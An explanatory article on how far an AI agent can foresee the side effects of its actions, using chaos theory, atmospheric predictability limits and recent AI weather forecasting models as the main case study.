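# Limits on an AI anticipating the side effects of its own actions

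## What it means to foresee a side effect

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an agent's action makes to the world beyond the task its operators set. An agent is any AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or the control program of a power station. Many side effects come from gaps in what the agent knows. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes nearby pedestrians. Driving fast is the best plan if the only goal is a short trip, and the car's model leaves out the fact that people dislike getting wet. A designer can add that fact once somebody notices the problem.

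Other side effects are harder to deal with because there is no missing fact to add. Weather is the usual example. Small disturbances grow over time, so an agent that moves any air will eventually change the weather somewhere, and even a very capable agent may be unable to work out how.

### An AI that cools a data centre

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that Google put in direct control of cooling at several data centres to keep them from overheating. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, then chose the one that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. Energy savings averaged around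 30 percent.

Those forecasts all concern the plant itself, and even there the evidence is thinner than one might expect. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely connecting a prediction's accuracy to the energy it saves.

Cooling a data centre moves its heat into the air outside. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports measurements around four sites near Phoenix, where researchers drove cars fitted with temperature sensors through nearby neighbourhoods. Air downwind was on average 1.3 to 1.6 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than air upwind, and at times 4 degrees warmer. The researchers could detect the effect up to a third of a mile away. A cooling AI that modelled only the plant would miss this warming, but a better model could include it.

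The moving air also has effects much further away, because each change of fan speed slightly alters the atmosphere and the difference spreads. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, the state that follows an action will differ fundamentally from the state that would have followed inaction. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of lifting a finger, which alters the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. The paper adds that people who talk informally about avoiding side effects usually mean effects that someone could at least partly predict.

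### Two courses of events, only one of them observed

A side effect is a difference between what happens when the agent acts and a baseline. Naiff and Goel list three candidates for the baseline: the world as it was when the agent started, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the world as it would be if the agent stopped acting now. The first is a poor choice because the world changes without the agent's help, and an agent that treated every such change as a departure from the baseline would have a reason to prevent it. Most work therefore uses some version of a baseline in which the agent does nothing.

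An AI either takes an action or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. If it speeds up its fans on Monday, nobody can observe what would have happened on Tuesday had it left them alone. Statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether a drug cured a patient, and call it the fundamental problem of causal inference. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes it as a logical limitation as well as a statistical one, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and no amount of data on that patient can reveal the other outcome.

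The standard remedy is to compare many cases. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that researchers need outcomes for several units because they can observe at most one of each unit's possible outcomes. They also need assumptions about how the units relate, since one patient's treatment might affect another patient's outcome. The Phoenix measurements use upwind air to estimate what the downwind air would have been like without the data centre, which is reasonable over a few city blocks.

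No comparable measurement is possible for a storm three weeks later. The planet has one atmosphere, and a disturbance in one part of it can reach the others. In *Predictability* (1972), the talk that made the butterfly effect famous, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz said that once we disturb the atmosphere, "we shall never know what would have happened if we did not disturb it." He also rejected using the weather forecast as a record of the undisturbed weather, because doing so assumes that small disturbances do not matter, which is the point in question. Meteorologists instead run a computer model twice from slightly different starting states and compare the results. All knowledge of the distant weather effects of a small action comes from models of this kind.

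### Trajectory, difference and odds

"Can the agent foresee the side effects of its action?" might be asking for any of several things, and the answers come apart.

The most demanding thing to foresee is the trajectory, the exact course that events take from a given starting state. Foreseeing the weather's trajectory means knowing where every storm will be and when.

An agent might instead foresee the exact difference its action makes, which can be much easier. Suppose the action adds 1.5 degrees of waste heat to a street. Nobody can say in January how hot the street will be on a particular afternoon in July, but the weather will be the same with or without the action, so it cancels when one temperature is subtracted from the other, leaving 1.5 degrees. This works only because the waste heat adds the same amount in any weather. In a chaotic system, the effect of a disturbance depends on the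 state it disturbs, so after enough time an agent could work out the exact difference only by working out both trajectories.

The least demanding kind of foresight is predicting how an action shifts the outcome distribution, which is the set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, an agent could predict whether its action makes a drought or a flood more likely without predicting which day the flood would come.

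Suppose a town gets rain on 30% of days, and consider 100 days long after the AI has adjusted its fans. Assume that by then the weather with the adjustment and the weather without it share only the local climate. The chance that a day is rainy in one case and dry in the other is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The adjustment has therefore changed the weather on about 42 days, but the expected number of rainy days is still 30, because about 21 dry days became wet and 21 wet days became dry.

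Suppose a different action makes the whole region wetter, raising the daily chance of rain to 40 percent. The same sum gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46.

| Action | Days with different weather from the baseline (expected, out of 100) | Rainy days (expected, out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 |
| Adjust the fans | 42 | 30 |
| Make the region wetter | 46 | 40 |

Counting changed days, the fan adjustment looks almost as drastic as a change of climate. Counting rain, it looks like doing nothing. The agent cannot name a single one of the 42 days or the 46 days in advance, yet it can foresee the ten extra days of rain, and those are what a farmer would want to know about. (How a penalty on changing the world would rank such actions is a problem for later.)

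The toy case assumes that a small disturbance does not change the climate. Lorenz proposed the same about the real atmosphere, where over the years tiny disturbances change the order of tornadoes and other weather events but not their frequency. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, the philosopher Brett Park explains why this should hold in a chaotic system, where changing the distant past will "effectively re-roll the dice." Of all the slightly different ways a butterfly might flap its wings, some lead to a tornado in Texas on a certain day and most do not. The same is true of all the ways it might not flap. If that day is far enough in the future, nearly the same proportion of each group leads to a tornado, and that proportion is the tornado's ordinary long-run probability.

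An action can leave the odds of an outcome unchanged for two different reasons. Park contrasts the butterfly with a man who sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze doesn't change the odds because no version of it could have stopped the tornado. Countless small variations in the butterfly's flap a month earlier would have stopped it, but they are too fine to make a tornado more or less likely with a flap than without one. An agent that learns only that the odds are the same cannot tell which situation it is in. In the butterfly's situation, a tornado that does strike probably would not have struck had the agent done nothing, because any particular tornado is so unlikely.

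Stable odds like these are common outside meteorology. *Transition Chances and Causation* argues that chaos usually hides the exact causes of an event but leaves a fixed chance that one type of event will lead to another. In its opening example, an epidemic, healthy people develop symptoms at a low rate at first and at a relatively high rate at the peak. A health official can use that rate without predicting who will infect whom.

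### How far ahead, and with what knowledge

Uncertainty is reducible if more data, better models or more thought would remove it, and irreducible otherwise. Uncertainty about the warm air downwind of a data centre was reducible, and researchers reduced it by measuring the air. Uncertainty about which days will be rainy next year is, as far as anyone can tell, mostly irreducible.

Forecasters usually express the boundary as a length of time, the forecast horizon, after which a forecast is no better than knowing the long-run averages. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) treats a variable as still predictable as long as the forecast distribution differs from the climatological one, which is the spread of values seen over many years. If it rains on 30 percent of days and the forecast for a date next spring is a 30 percent chance of rain, that date is beyond the horizon.

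Kieu (2021), in *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity*, stresses that how far ahead the weather can be predicted depends on the variable. The limit is typically about two weeks for large-scale pressure patterns and can be much shorter for the rate of rainfall. Broad quantities may also be predictable further ahead than detailed ones. Lorenz thought that a week's total rainfall might be predictable further ahead than the day-by-day pattern. Describing the world by such broad quantities is called coarse-graining.

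Each horizon also has two versions. The practical limit is the horizon with today's data and models, and the intrinsic limit is the one that would remain with nearly perfect data and models. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026), on electricity supply, draws the same distinction between the "realized" predictability that a given model achieves and the "intrinsic" predictability of the data, and notes that a model's accuracy measures only realized predictability.

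An agent's failure to foresee some harm does not show that the harm was unforeseeable. Kieu makes this point about hurricane forecasts, where errors mix several sources of uncertainty and so hide any intrinsic limit on prediction. In 1972, Lorenz blamed most of the forecast errors of his day on sparse observations, incomplete physics and rough approximations, all of which he expected research to improve. Researchers often estimate the intrinsic limit by testing a model against its own simulations, so if the model is inaccurate, the estimate may be too.

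A side effect can also have quite a different horizon from the outcome it changes. The forecast for a Phoenix afternoon next July is no better than the long-run average, so the temperature is beyond the horizon. But if the data centre keeps running, it raises the long-run average downwind, and that increase stays foreseeable for as long as the heat keeps coming. The effect of one fan adjustment on the odds of rain instead fades to nothing, as the weather with the adjustment and the weather without it settle into the same climate.

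### What "impossible in principle" can mean

People who say that nobody could foresee something even in principle may mean that measurement is limited. No instrument records the position of every parcel of air, and in a chaotic system the effects of what it misses eventually dominate. *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy* (2011) reports that some people consider this only a practical obstacle, because infinitely precise data would make a chaotic system predictable in theory. But no agent will have such data, and the paper adds that disturbances from outside the region being modelled can also upset a forecast. Park mentions a stronger possibility, that the full equations of fluid motion have a finite prediction horizon that no improvement in the data can extend.

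Limited computation also restricts what an agent can foresee. Even with a perfect description of the atmosphere, an agent would have to calculate the weather before it happened, and repeat the calculation for every action it was considering. Gamble and Gao put the number of possible actions for their cooling system in the billions. Saisubramanian and colleagues list the amount of computation required as one reason agents use simplified models.

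Logical limits are different in kind because better instruments and faster computers do not help with them. Suppose the AI must announce whether an engineer will override it, and the engineer has resolved to do the opposite of whatever it announces, so no announcement can be correct. The unobserved baseline is a milder logical limit. It stops anyone from checking afterwards what difference a single action made, but it does not stop the agent from forecasting that difference.

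A more capable agent can expect to considerably reduce the limits set by poor measurement and slow computation, but not those set by logic. Which side effects can an agent of any capability still foresee, and how should it handle the rest?

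## Chaos and the limit on forecast range

Better measurement can extend a forecast, but how far depends on how quickly errors grow. According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, physicists assumed until the nineteenth century that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. This assumption works well for planets and comets but eventually fails in a chaotic system, even if the laws of motion are simple and contain no randomness. The lecture notes *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) explain that a system can be deterministic without being predictable, though people often confuse the two terms.

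Lorenz came across the problem by accident. In 1961, as Campbell (2025), in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*, tells the story, he reran a weather program with about a dozen variables and typed in .506 where the first run had used .506127. He went for coffee and returned to find completely different weather. In 1963 he published a much smaller model of convection, the churning of a fluid heated from below. It has only three variables:

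dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X measures how fast the fluid turns over, Y and Z describe how its temperature varies, and σ, r and b are constants (usually 10, 28 and 8/3). Only two terms, XZ and XY, multiply one variable by another, but they are enough to make long-range prediction impossible in practice.

### The horizon formula

Take two copies of a chaotic system whose starting states differ by a small amount δ. While the gap between them stays small, it grows on average like

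gap after time t = δ × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. A positive λ is the mark of chaos.

Now let δ be the error in a forecaster's knowledge of the starting state, and let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast lasts until time T, when δ × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking the natural logarithm, ln, gives

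T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better instruments reduce the starting error δ, but the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds the same amount, (ln 10)/λ, to the horizon.

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how quickly two nearly identical pinball shots diverge. The pinball bounces between three round disks with a radius R of 2 cm, set in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm, on a flat, frictionless board. Two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance apart, strike a disk at slightly different angles because it is curved. If the points of impact are an angle dθ apart, as seen from the centre of the disk, the balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L × dθ apart. They started at most R × dθ apart, so each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at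 least 2L/R, which is 5.

Suppose the starting error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk dead centre, the other misses it.

In this game λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. Tenfold better precision therefore extends the forecast by 2.30/1.61 = 1.4 bounces, and millionfold better precision extends it by 8.6. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error reaches 2 cm after a little over 3 bounces. With one a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, it takes just under 12.

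Heninger argues that nobody, however intelligent, can measure the ball's position more precisely than about the width of an atom, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's speed less certain the more exactly its position is fixed. This overstates what quantum mechanics rules out. A steel pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for an object that heavy the principle alone would allow a precision of very roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The obstacles at the scale of an atom are more ordinary, such as the fact that the ball and the disks are made of separate atoms that constantly jostle. Even so, a measurement ten million times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten bounces.

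### Why smaller grid boxes stop helping

In this formula, the horizon grows slowly as δ shrinks but has no upper limit, so a forecaster with sufficiently good data could predict as far ahead as they liked. The Oxford physicist Tim Palmer notes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that forecasts from the three-variable model do converge on the truth as the starting error goes to zero. But that model leaves out the interaction between large and small scales, which is important in real weather. A storm system 1,000 km across contains clouds, the clouds contain gusts, and the gusts contain smaller eddies, all of which affect one another.

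In 1969 Lorenz modelled a flow with many scales of motion and concluded that, within a fixed time, two states that differ by a small error become as different as two states picked at random. Making the initial error smaller does not lengthen that time, because errors in smaller features grow faster. In his 1972 talk, Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of large weather systems double about every three days. Errors in single clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside those clouds double even sooner.

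Palmer shows where this leads with some simple arithmetic. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models of 2024, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect, that the boxes are the only source of error, and that forecasts are good for 7 days. Halving the width of the boxes brings smaller motions into the model. If errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement buys 3.5 days instead of another 7. The next halving buys 1.75 days. Halving the boxes forever gives

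7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 7 × 2 = 14 days

Ten halvings would shrink the boxes to about 10 metres and bring the horizon to within ten minutes of the 14-day limit. All further halvings combined would add only those ten minutes. Palmer chose the ratio of ½ to keep the sum easy, but any fixed ratio below 1 also gives a finite total.

This seems to contradict the fact that the equations are deterministic, since a forecast with exactly zero error could in theory run forever. Palmer's answer is that the limit as error approaches zero is singular, meaning that what happens as the error shrinks towards zero differs from what happens at zero. He borrows an illustration from the physicist Michael Berry. The smaller the piece of maggot you find after biting into an apple, the more of the maggot you have eaten. By that pattern, finding no maggot should mean you have eaten a whole one, but it may just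 mean that the apple never had one.

Budanur and Kantz (2022), in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*, looked for the same effect in simulated turbulence. They ran the equations of fluid motion on grids with different spacings and measured how quickly tiny errors grew. The growth rate rose as the grid spacing fell, roughly as the spacing to the power −0.32. If the starting error shrinks in proportion to the spacing, one spacing gives the longest forecast horizon, and any finer grid shortens it. Their calculation assumes the error keeps growing at its fastest rate until the forecast fails, so it probably overstates how much a finer grid shortens the horizon. Still, forecasters know the problem from experience. Germany's weather service, for example, runs its 2.2 km grid model only 27 hours ahead.

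### Eddy turnover and the slope of the spectrum

Whether the series has a finite sum depends on how the flow's energy is divided between large and small eddies. The energy spectrum E(k) gives the kinetic energy at each wavenumber k, where k is larger for smaller eddies. Over wide ranges of eddy size, the spectrum follows a power law, E(k) ∝ k^(−p), and meteorologists call −p the slope.

The key quantity is the eddy turnover time τ, roughly the time an eddy takes to go round once. It is also roughly the time an error takes to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. The energy in eddies near wavenumber k is about k × E(k), so their speed is about the square root of that. Their size is about 1/k. Dividing size by speed gives

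τ ∝ k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2)

which is the form in ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a lecture from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Substituting the power law gives τ ∝ k^((p−3)/2).

With a slope of −5/3, this is τ ∝ k^(−2/3). Each time the eddies halve in size, k doubles and the turnover time falls to 0.63 of what it was. If the largest eddies have turnover time τ₀, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after about

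τ₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7 τ₀

With a slope of −3, the exponent is zero and eddies of every size have the same turnover time. The sum becomes τ₀ × (1 + 1 + 1 + …), which grows without limit. Halving the size of the smallest uncertain eddies always adds the same amount of time to the forecast range, as halving δ does in the formula for simple chaos.

Palmer's *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* uses the same geometric series to argue that three-dimensional turbulence, which typically has a slope of −5/3, has a finite horizon. According to Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, the atmosphere's spectrum has a slope close to −3 for the large weather systems on a forecaster's map and close to −5/3 for smaller features. In this theory, the large systems would be predictable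 indefinitely if they were alone, and the smaller motions cause the finite limit.

According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, critics of Lorenz's model mainly objected that it combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a −5/3 spectrum. Judt reports that turbulence models of varying sophistication have since confirmed the theory, although it strictly applies only to turbulence that is the same everywhere and in every direction, and atmospheric turbulence is not.

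### Why a huge Lyapunov exponent does not rule out forecasts

Large eddies in the air remain predictable for much longer than the Lyapunov exponent λ alone would suggest. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, consider a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, which take about 100 seconds to turn over. The Reynolds number, a standard measure of how turbulent a flow is, is then about a billion. They estimate λ as the square root of the Reynolds number, divided by the turnover time, or about 300 per second. At that rate, a very small error would double about every two milliseconds. The smallest eddies move at about 6 cm per second, and an error of that size, if it kept growing at the same rate, would reach 10 metres per second in about a sixtieth of a second. The large eddies, however, remain predictable for about 100 seconds.

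The fast growth happens in the smallest eddies, and it stops when the forecast has those eddies completely wrong. After that, the error can grow only as larger and slower eddies go wrong too. To describe this, Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which is the growth rate of an error of a given size. One way to measure it is to time how long an error of size δ takes to grow by a chosen factor r, and average over many trials:

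λ(δ) = (ln r) / (average time to grow from δ to rδ)

For extremely small errors, this growth rate equals the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. For larger errors in turbulence, it falls as 1/δ², so an error ten times as large grows at a hundredth of the rate. In the example above, an error of 0.1 metres per second grows at about 100 per second, an error of 1 metre per second at about 1 per second, and an error of 10 metres per second at about 0.01 per second.

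Adding up the time spent at each size gives a different horizon formula:

T ≈ τ₀ × (Δ² − δ²)/U²

where U is the speed of the largest eddies. The starting error hardly matters once it is well below Δ. With U and Δ both at 10 metres per second, halving a starting error of 1 metre per second adds less than one second to a horizon of about 100. The formula also explains an everyday observation that Aurell and colleagues mention: forecasters can predict the weather about ten days ahead, but nobody can say how the wind will blow at a street corner from one moment to the next.

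Below the size of the smallest eddies, the ordinary exponential formula applies again, so an agent could in principle extend its forecast by reducing its error. But to gain just one more turnover time, 100 seconds in this example, it would have to reduce its error by a factor of e^31,600, which is about a one followed by 13,700 zeros. Long before that, even a very advanced agent would be limited by thermal noise, the random motion of molecules, which no forecaster controls.

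Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite horizon is a rigorous property of the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of ordinary fluids. The question is related to the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem on whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions. A paper by Valadão and colleagues, dated November 2026, supports the finite horizon with scaling arguments and simulations of a simplified model, but does not prove it. Even if someone proved that the equations have no finite horizon, longer forecasts would require more precision than thermal noise allows.

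### Estimates for the real atmosphere

Lorenz (1975) noted that chaos theory guarantees an eventual loss of predictability but doesn't determine how quickly this happens. In 1963 he thought the limit could be "a few days or a few centuries", and by 1969 he had narrowed it to about three weeks, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*. Meteorologists estimate the rate with twin experiments, in which they compare model runs that start out nearly identical to see how long they stay similar.

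The best-known modern estimate comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They used the European Centre's global model, with a 9 km grid, to make sets of ten 20-day forecasts from three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. When the starting states differed by as much as real measurements leave uncertain, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become as different as they would ever be. When the starting differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days.

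So there is room for improvement. Useful forecasts reached about 10 days ahead at the time of the study, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a tenfold cut in the starting error would add up to 5 more. Halving the error would add about 2. But if the simple formula held, every further tenfold cut would buy the same few days again, and their results suggest otherwise. The errors closely followed the equation

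dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The number α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β is the error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep supplying. If β were zero, a small enough starting error would take as long as anyone liked to grow. Because β is above zero, error appears even when ε starts at nothing. Reducing the starting error to one ten-billionth of the maximum gave almost the same curve as the tenfold cut, and Zhang and colleagues put the gain from such further reductions at perhaps hours or even minutes.

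Smaller features had much shorter limits: under 3 days for those smaller than 200 km, under 5 days for those smaller than 400 km, and under 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 km.

Judt ran a different global model on a 4 km grid, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. He made a 21-day control run and three copies with random temperature changes of about a hundredth of a degree, far smaller than any measurement error. Within 12 hours the differences had grown rapidly in stormy regions, and by day 5 they had spread through the whole lower atmosphere. They doubled in less than an hour at first, but took about 1.6 days to double between days 3 and 10. The growth rate fell steadily for the first two days, as theory predicts for a slope of −5/3, then stayed nearly constant, as it predicts for −3. Only one pair of runs was long enough to show the limit, which it reached on day 17.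 Judt reports the limit as "around 2–3 weeks".

In Judt's runs, the errors grew at all sizes at once. The growth rates still support a finite limit on forecast range, but Lorenz's picture, in which an error passes from each eddy to one twice its size, is too simple.

The limit also varies by region. *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (2020) used output from the same runs and found that the atmosphere is predictable for longer in the tropics than in the other two regions. It also concluded that current forecasts have not reached the limits, especially in the tropics. Simulations with another global model, on twelve dates spread over a year, put the limit for the middle latitudes at about 17 days.

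The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods of Zhang and colleagues partly because of model error. Sun (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answers that this concern does not apply to the intrinsic limit. That is true by definition, but the number of days still depends on the model because each experiment tests a model against itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future models might change the number, and they suspect their own figure is somewhat optimistic because finer models will contain more fast-growing small motions. Models with different grids and physics agree, which is good evidence for a limit of a few weeks but weaker evidence for 15 days rather than 20. Machine-learning models have since reopened that question.

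### What a butterfly can do

According to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography*, Philip Merilees, who convened the session for Lorenz's 1972 talk, supplied its butterfly title while Lorenz was abroad. Lorenz himself had used the image of a sea gull.

Scientists still disagree about what the butterfly effect is. Palmer uses "the real butterfly effect" to mean the finite forecast horizon in the 1969 paper, which the 1963 model lacks. Bo-Wen Shen, a mathematician at San Diego State University, debated it with him in *Physics Today* in 2024. According to Campbell, Shen considers the butterfly a metaphor and says nobody has proved or disproved that a tiny disturbance can create an organized one far away. Roger Pielke Sr., an atmospheric scientist, goes further, saying that a flap cannot lead to a tornado "under any circumstances".

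This dispute is partly about words, because Palmer and Pielke make different claims. Palmer's is about how far ahead forecasts can reach, and it could be true even if no butterfly ever helped cause a tornado. Pielke's is about physical causes, and simulations offer some evidence on it. Valadão and colleagues added a disturbance to their simplified model at a scale small enough for viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, to damp it directly. The disturbance first shrank, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and then grew exponentially. They conclude that the literal butterfly effect is possible in theory, but that the early damping may leave the disturbance indistinguishable from thermal noise. Their model has no spatial layout, so it cannot show whether a flap in one place would help form a tornado in another.

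It is much easier to argue that an industrial fan eventually changes the weather than that a butterfly does. Viscous damping weakens with the square of a disturbance's size, and a large fan stirs air over metres, while viscosity dominates only at scales of around a millimetre or less. Judt's experiment is the closest thing to a test. Temperature differences of a hundredth of a degree eventually changed the weather everywhere in the model, but Judt spread them over the whole globe. A disturbance from a single building would presumably take somewhat longer to have the same effect.

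Forecasters have another reason to discount tiny disturbances such as a butterfly's wingbeats. Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, examined sets of forecasts for two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales. They suggest that these large-scale errors, rather than errors in the smallest eddies, may often limit forecasts of medium-sized features. However, a disturbance too small to spoil a forecast can still be a side effect of an AI's action.

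### Why averages outlast trajectories

In a twin experiment, the error grows until the two runs differ as much as two randomly chosen days from the same season, then levels off. Judt, for instance, sets this ceiling at twice the climatological variance, the usual measure of how widely the weather varies around its average. The factor of two appears because the difference between two independent quantities with the same variance has twice that variance. At the ceiling, one run contains no information about the other beyond their shared climate.

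The three-variable model shows why climate remains predictable. From all but a few exceptional starting points, its state soon settles onto the same two-winged shape, called an attractor, and moves around it without ever repeating itself. After a while it is impossible to predict which wing the state will be on, but in the long run it spends half its time on each, and the average value of Z is the same for almost any starting point. These averages depend on σ, r and b, so a forecaster who knows those three numbers can calculate them without knowing the starting state, and can also calculate how they would shift if r changed.

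Sunlight, greenhouse gases and the layout of land and sea play a similar role for the real climate. Anyone can predict years ahead that January in Berlin will be colder than July, because the difference depends on the angle of the sun and not on today's weather. Predicting the effect of more carbon dioxide is harder but is the same kind of problem. The forecaster needs to know how the distribution of outcomes responds to a lasting change in conditions, and small errors in today's wind measurements matter very little.

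Zhang and colleagues point out that probabilistic forecasts can remain better than climatology beyond two weeks for some large, slow features of the atmosphere. Meteorologists typically make these forecasts by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states and counting how often each outcome occurs. The spread of the results also shows how predictable the weather is on a given day, which varies a good deal. Palmer describes how relief agencies now choose a probability threshold in advance and, if the forecast probability of an extreme event passes it, send food, medicine and shelter before the event happens.

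Forecasts of averages and odds can still be wrong, for reasons that have little to do with imprecise data. When Palmer added continual random noise to the three-variable model, it stayed on each wing for longer before crossing to the other. A single small disturbance changes only the order of events, but continual noise can also change their statistics. Many climate models represent clouds and other small-scale processes by fixed formulas with no randomness, and Palmer thinks this causes part of their long-term errors. Better models can reduce these errors, unlike the error in a forecast of next month's storms.

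## What AI weather models have and have not changed

Weather is the best-measured test of whether a more capable forecaster sees further ahead, because meteorologists can compare every forecast with the weather that followed. AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation. A neural network takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, usually 6 to 24, without solving the equations of fluid motion. To forecast further ahead, it takes each output as its next input. Most of these networks learn from about 40 years of past weather in ERA5. This dataset is a reanalysis, meaning that meteorologists combined old observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals.

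### A day gained on hurricanes

The clearest gain is in hurricane forecasting. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) presented Google DeepMind's model, WeatherNext Cyclones, in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. Its three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier two-day forecasts, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources WeatherNext AI Cyclone Forecasting Model* (2026). The researchers report an average gain of a day or more over the leading operational models for storms between 2023 and 2025, in a summary quoted in Human Progress' *AI Extends Lead Time for Global Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*. Five days ahead, the model missed a storm's position by about 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the European Centre's set of forecasts, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився передбачати траєкторію ураганів на добу раніше* (2026).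 Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September it was the most accurate track model of the 2026 season, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

The model also helps estimate the odds of rare events. It can generate up to 1,000 possible courses for a storm, and a full 15-day forecast takes less than a minute. An outcome with a 1 percent chance will appear on average about ten times in 1,000 simulated storms but only 0.5 times in 50, which is too few to estimate its odds. InternetUA reports that in 2025 the model's forecasts showed early on a high risk that Hurricane Melissa would reach the top category before it hit Jamaica.

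All of this moves the practical limit, which was still several days short of the intrinsic limit. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have also begun to rival physics-based ones at about a month ahead. But that comparison uses probabilistic scores, and a forecast can score well without specifying the weather on any particular day.

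### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the intrinsic limit itself. They took GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, and searched for starting states that would make its forecasts last longer. They used a version with a grid of one degree, about 110 km at the equator, and weather from 2020, a year outside the model's training data. For each forecast, the search went as follows:

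1. GraphCast makes a two-day forecast from the ERA5 starting state.
2. The program compares every six-hourly step with what ERA5 records for that time, and averages the squared errors into a single number, L.
3. It calculates the gradient of L, which gives the amount by which L would change if each temperature, wind speed or humidity in the starting state were slightly different.
4. It shifts the starting state a little in the direction that lowers L. In symbols, new state = old state − η × gradient, where η sets the size of the shift.
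5. It repeats these steps up to 100 times, then lengthens the forecast by three days and carries on from the improved starting state.

GraphCast needs two starting states six hours apart, which together hold roughly ten million numbers, so the search has plenty to adjust.

Vonich and Hakim ran it for 732 forecasts, two for each day of the year, and extended each to 14 days. Ten days ahead, the squared error was on average 86 percent lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted states, with reductions ranging from 77 to 91 percent. This means the typical error fell by a little over 60 percent. For 61 of the starting dates, they extended the forecasts to 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones at 5. They matched the real large-scale pressure patterns better than chance for 33 days and stayed above the usual threshold for practical usefulness for 27.5 days.

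Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the second step needs a record of the weather being predicted. Similarly, someone who has filmed a pinball shot can adjust the launch on a simulated table by ever smaller amounts until the simulated ball follows the same path for 20 bounces. This proves that a suitable launch exists, but it doesn't help a player predict the next shot, which hasn't been filmed yet.

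Two further findings suggest that a forecaster could work out little of the adjustment in advance. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. A forecaster could calculate the average adjustment from past cases and add it to today's starting state, but when Vonich and Hakim did this, the error fell by only 1 to 2 percent over 30 days. The rest of the adjustment varies from day to day. For temperature and wind, the resemblance between one day's adjustment and later ones mostly disappears within a day or two. The adjustments are also about as large as the usual errors in estimating the atmosphere's state, so a forecaster probably couldn't use the day's observations to pick out the optimized state from countless others.

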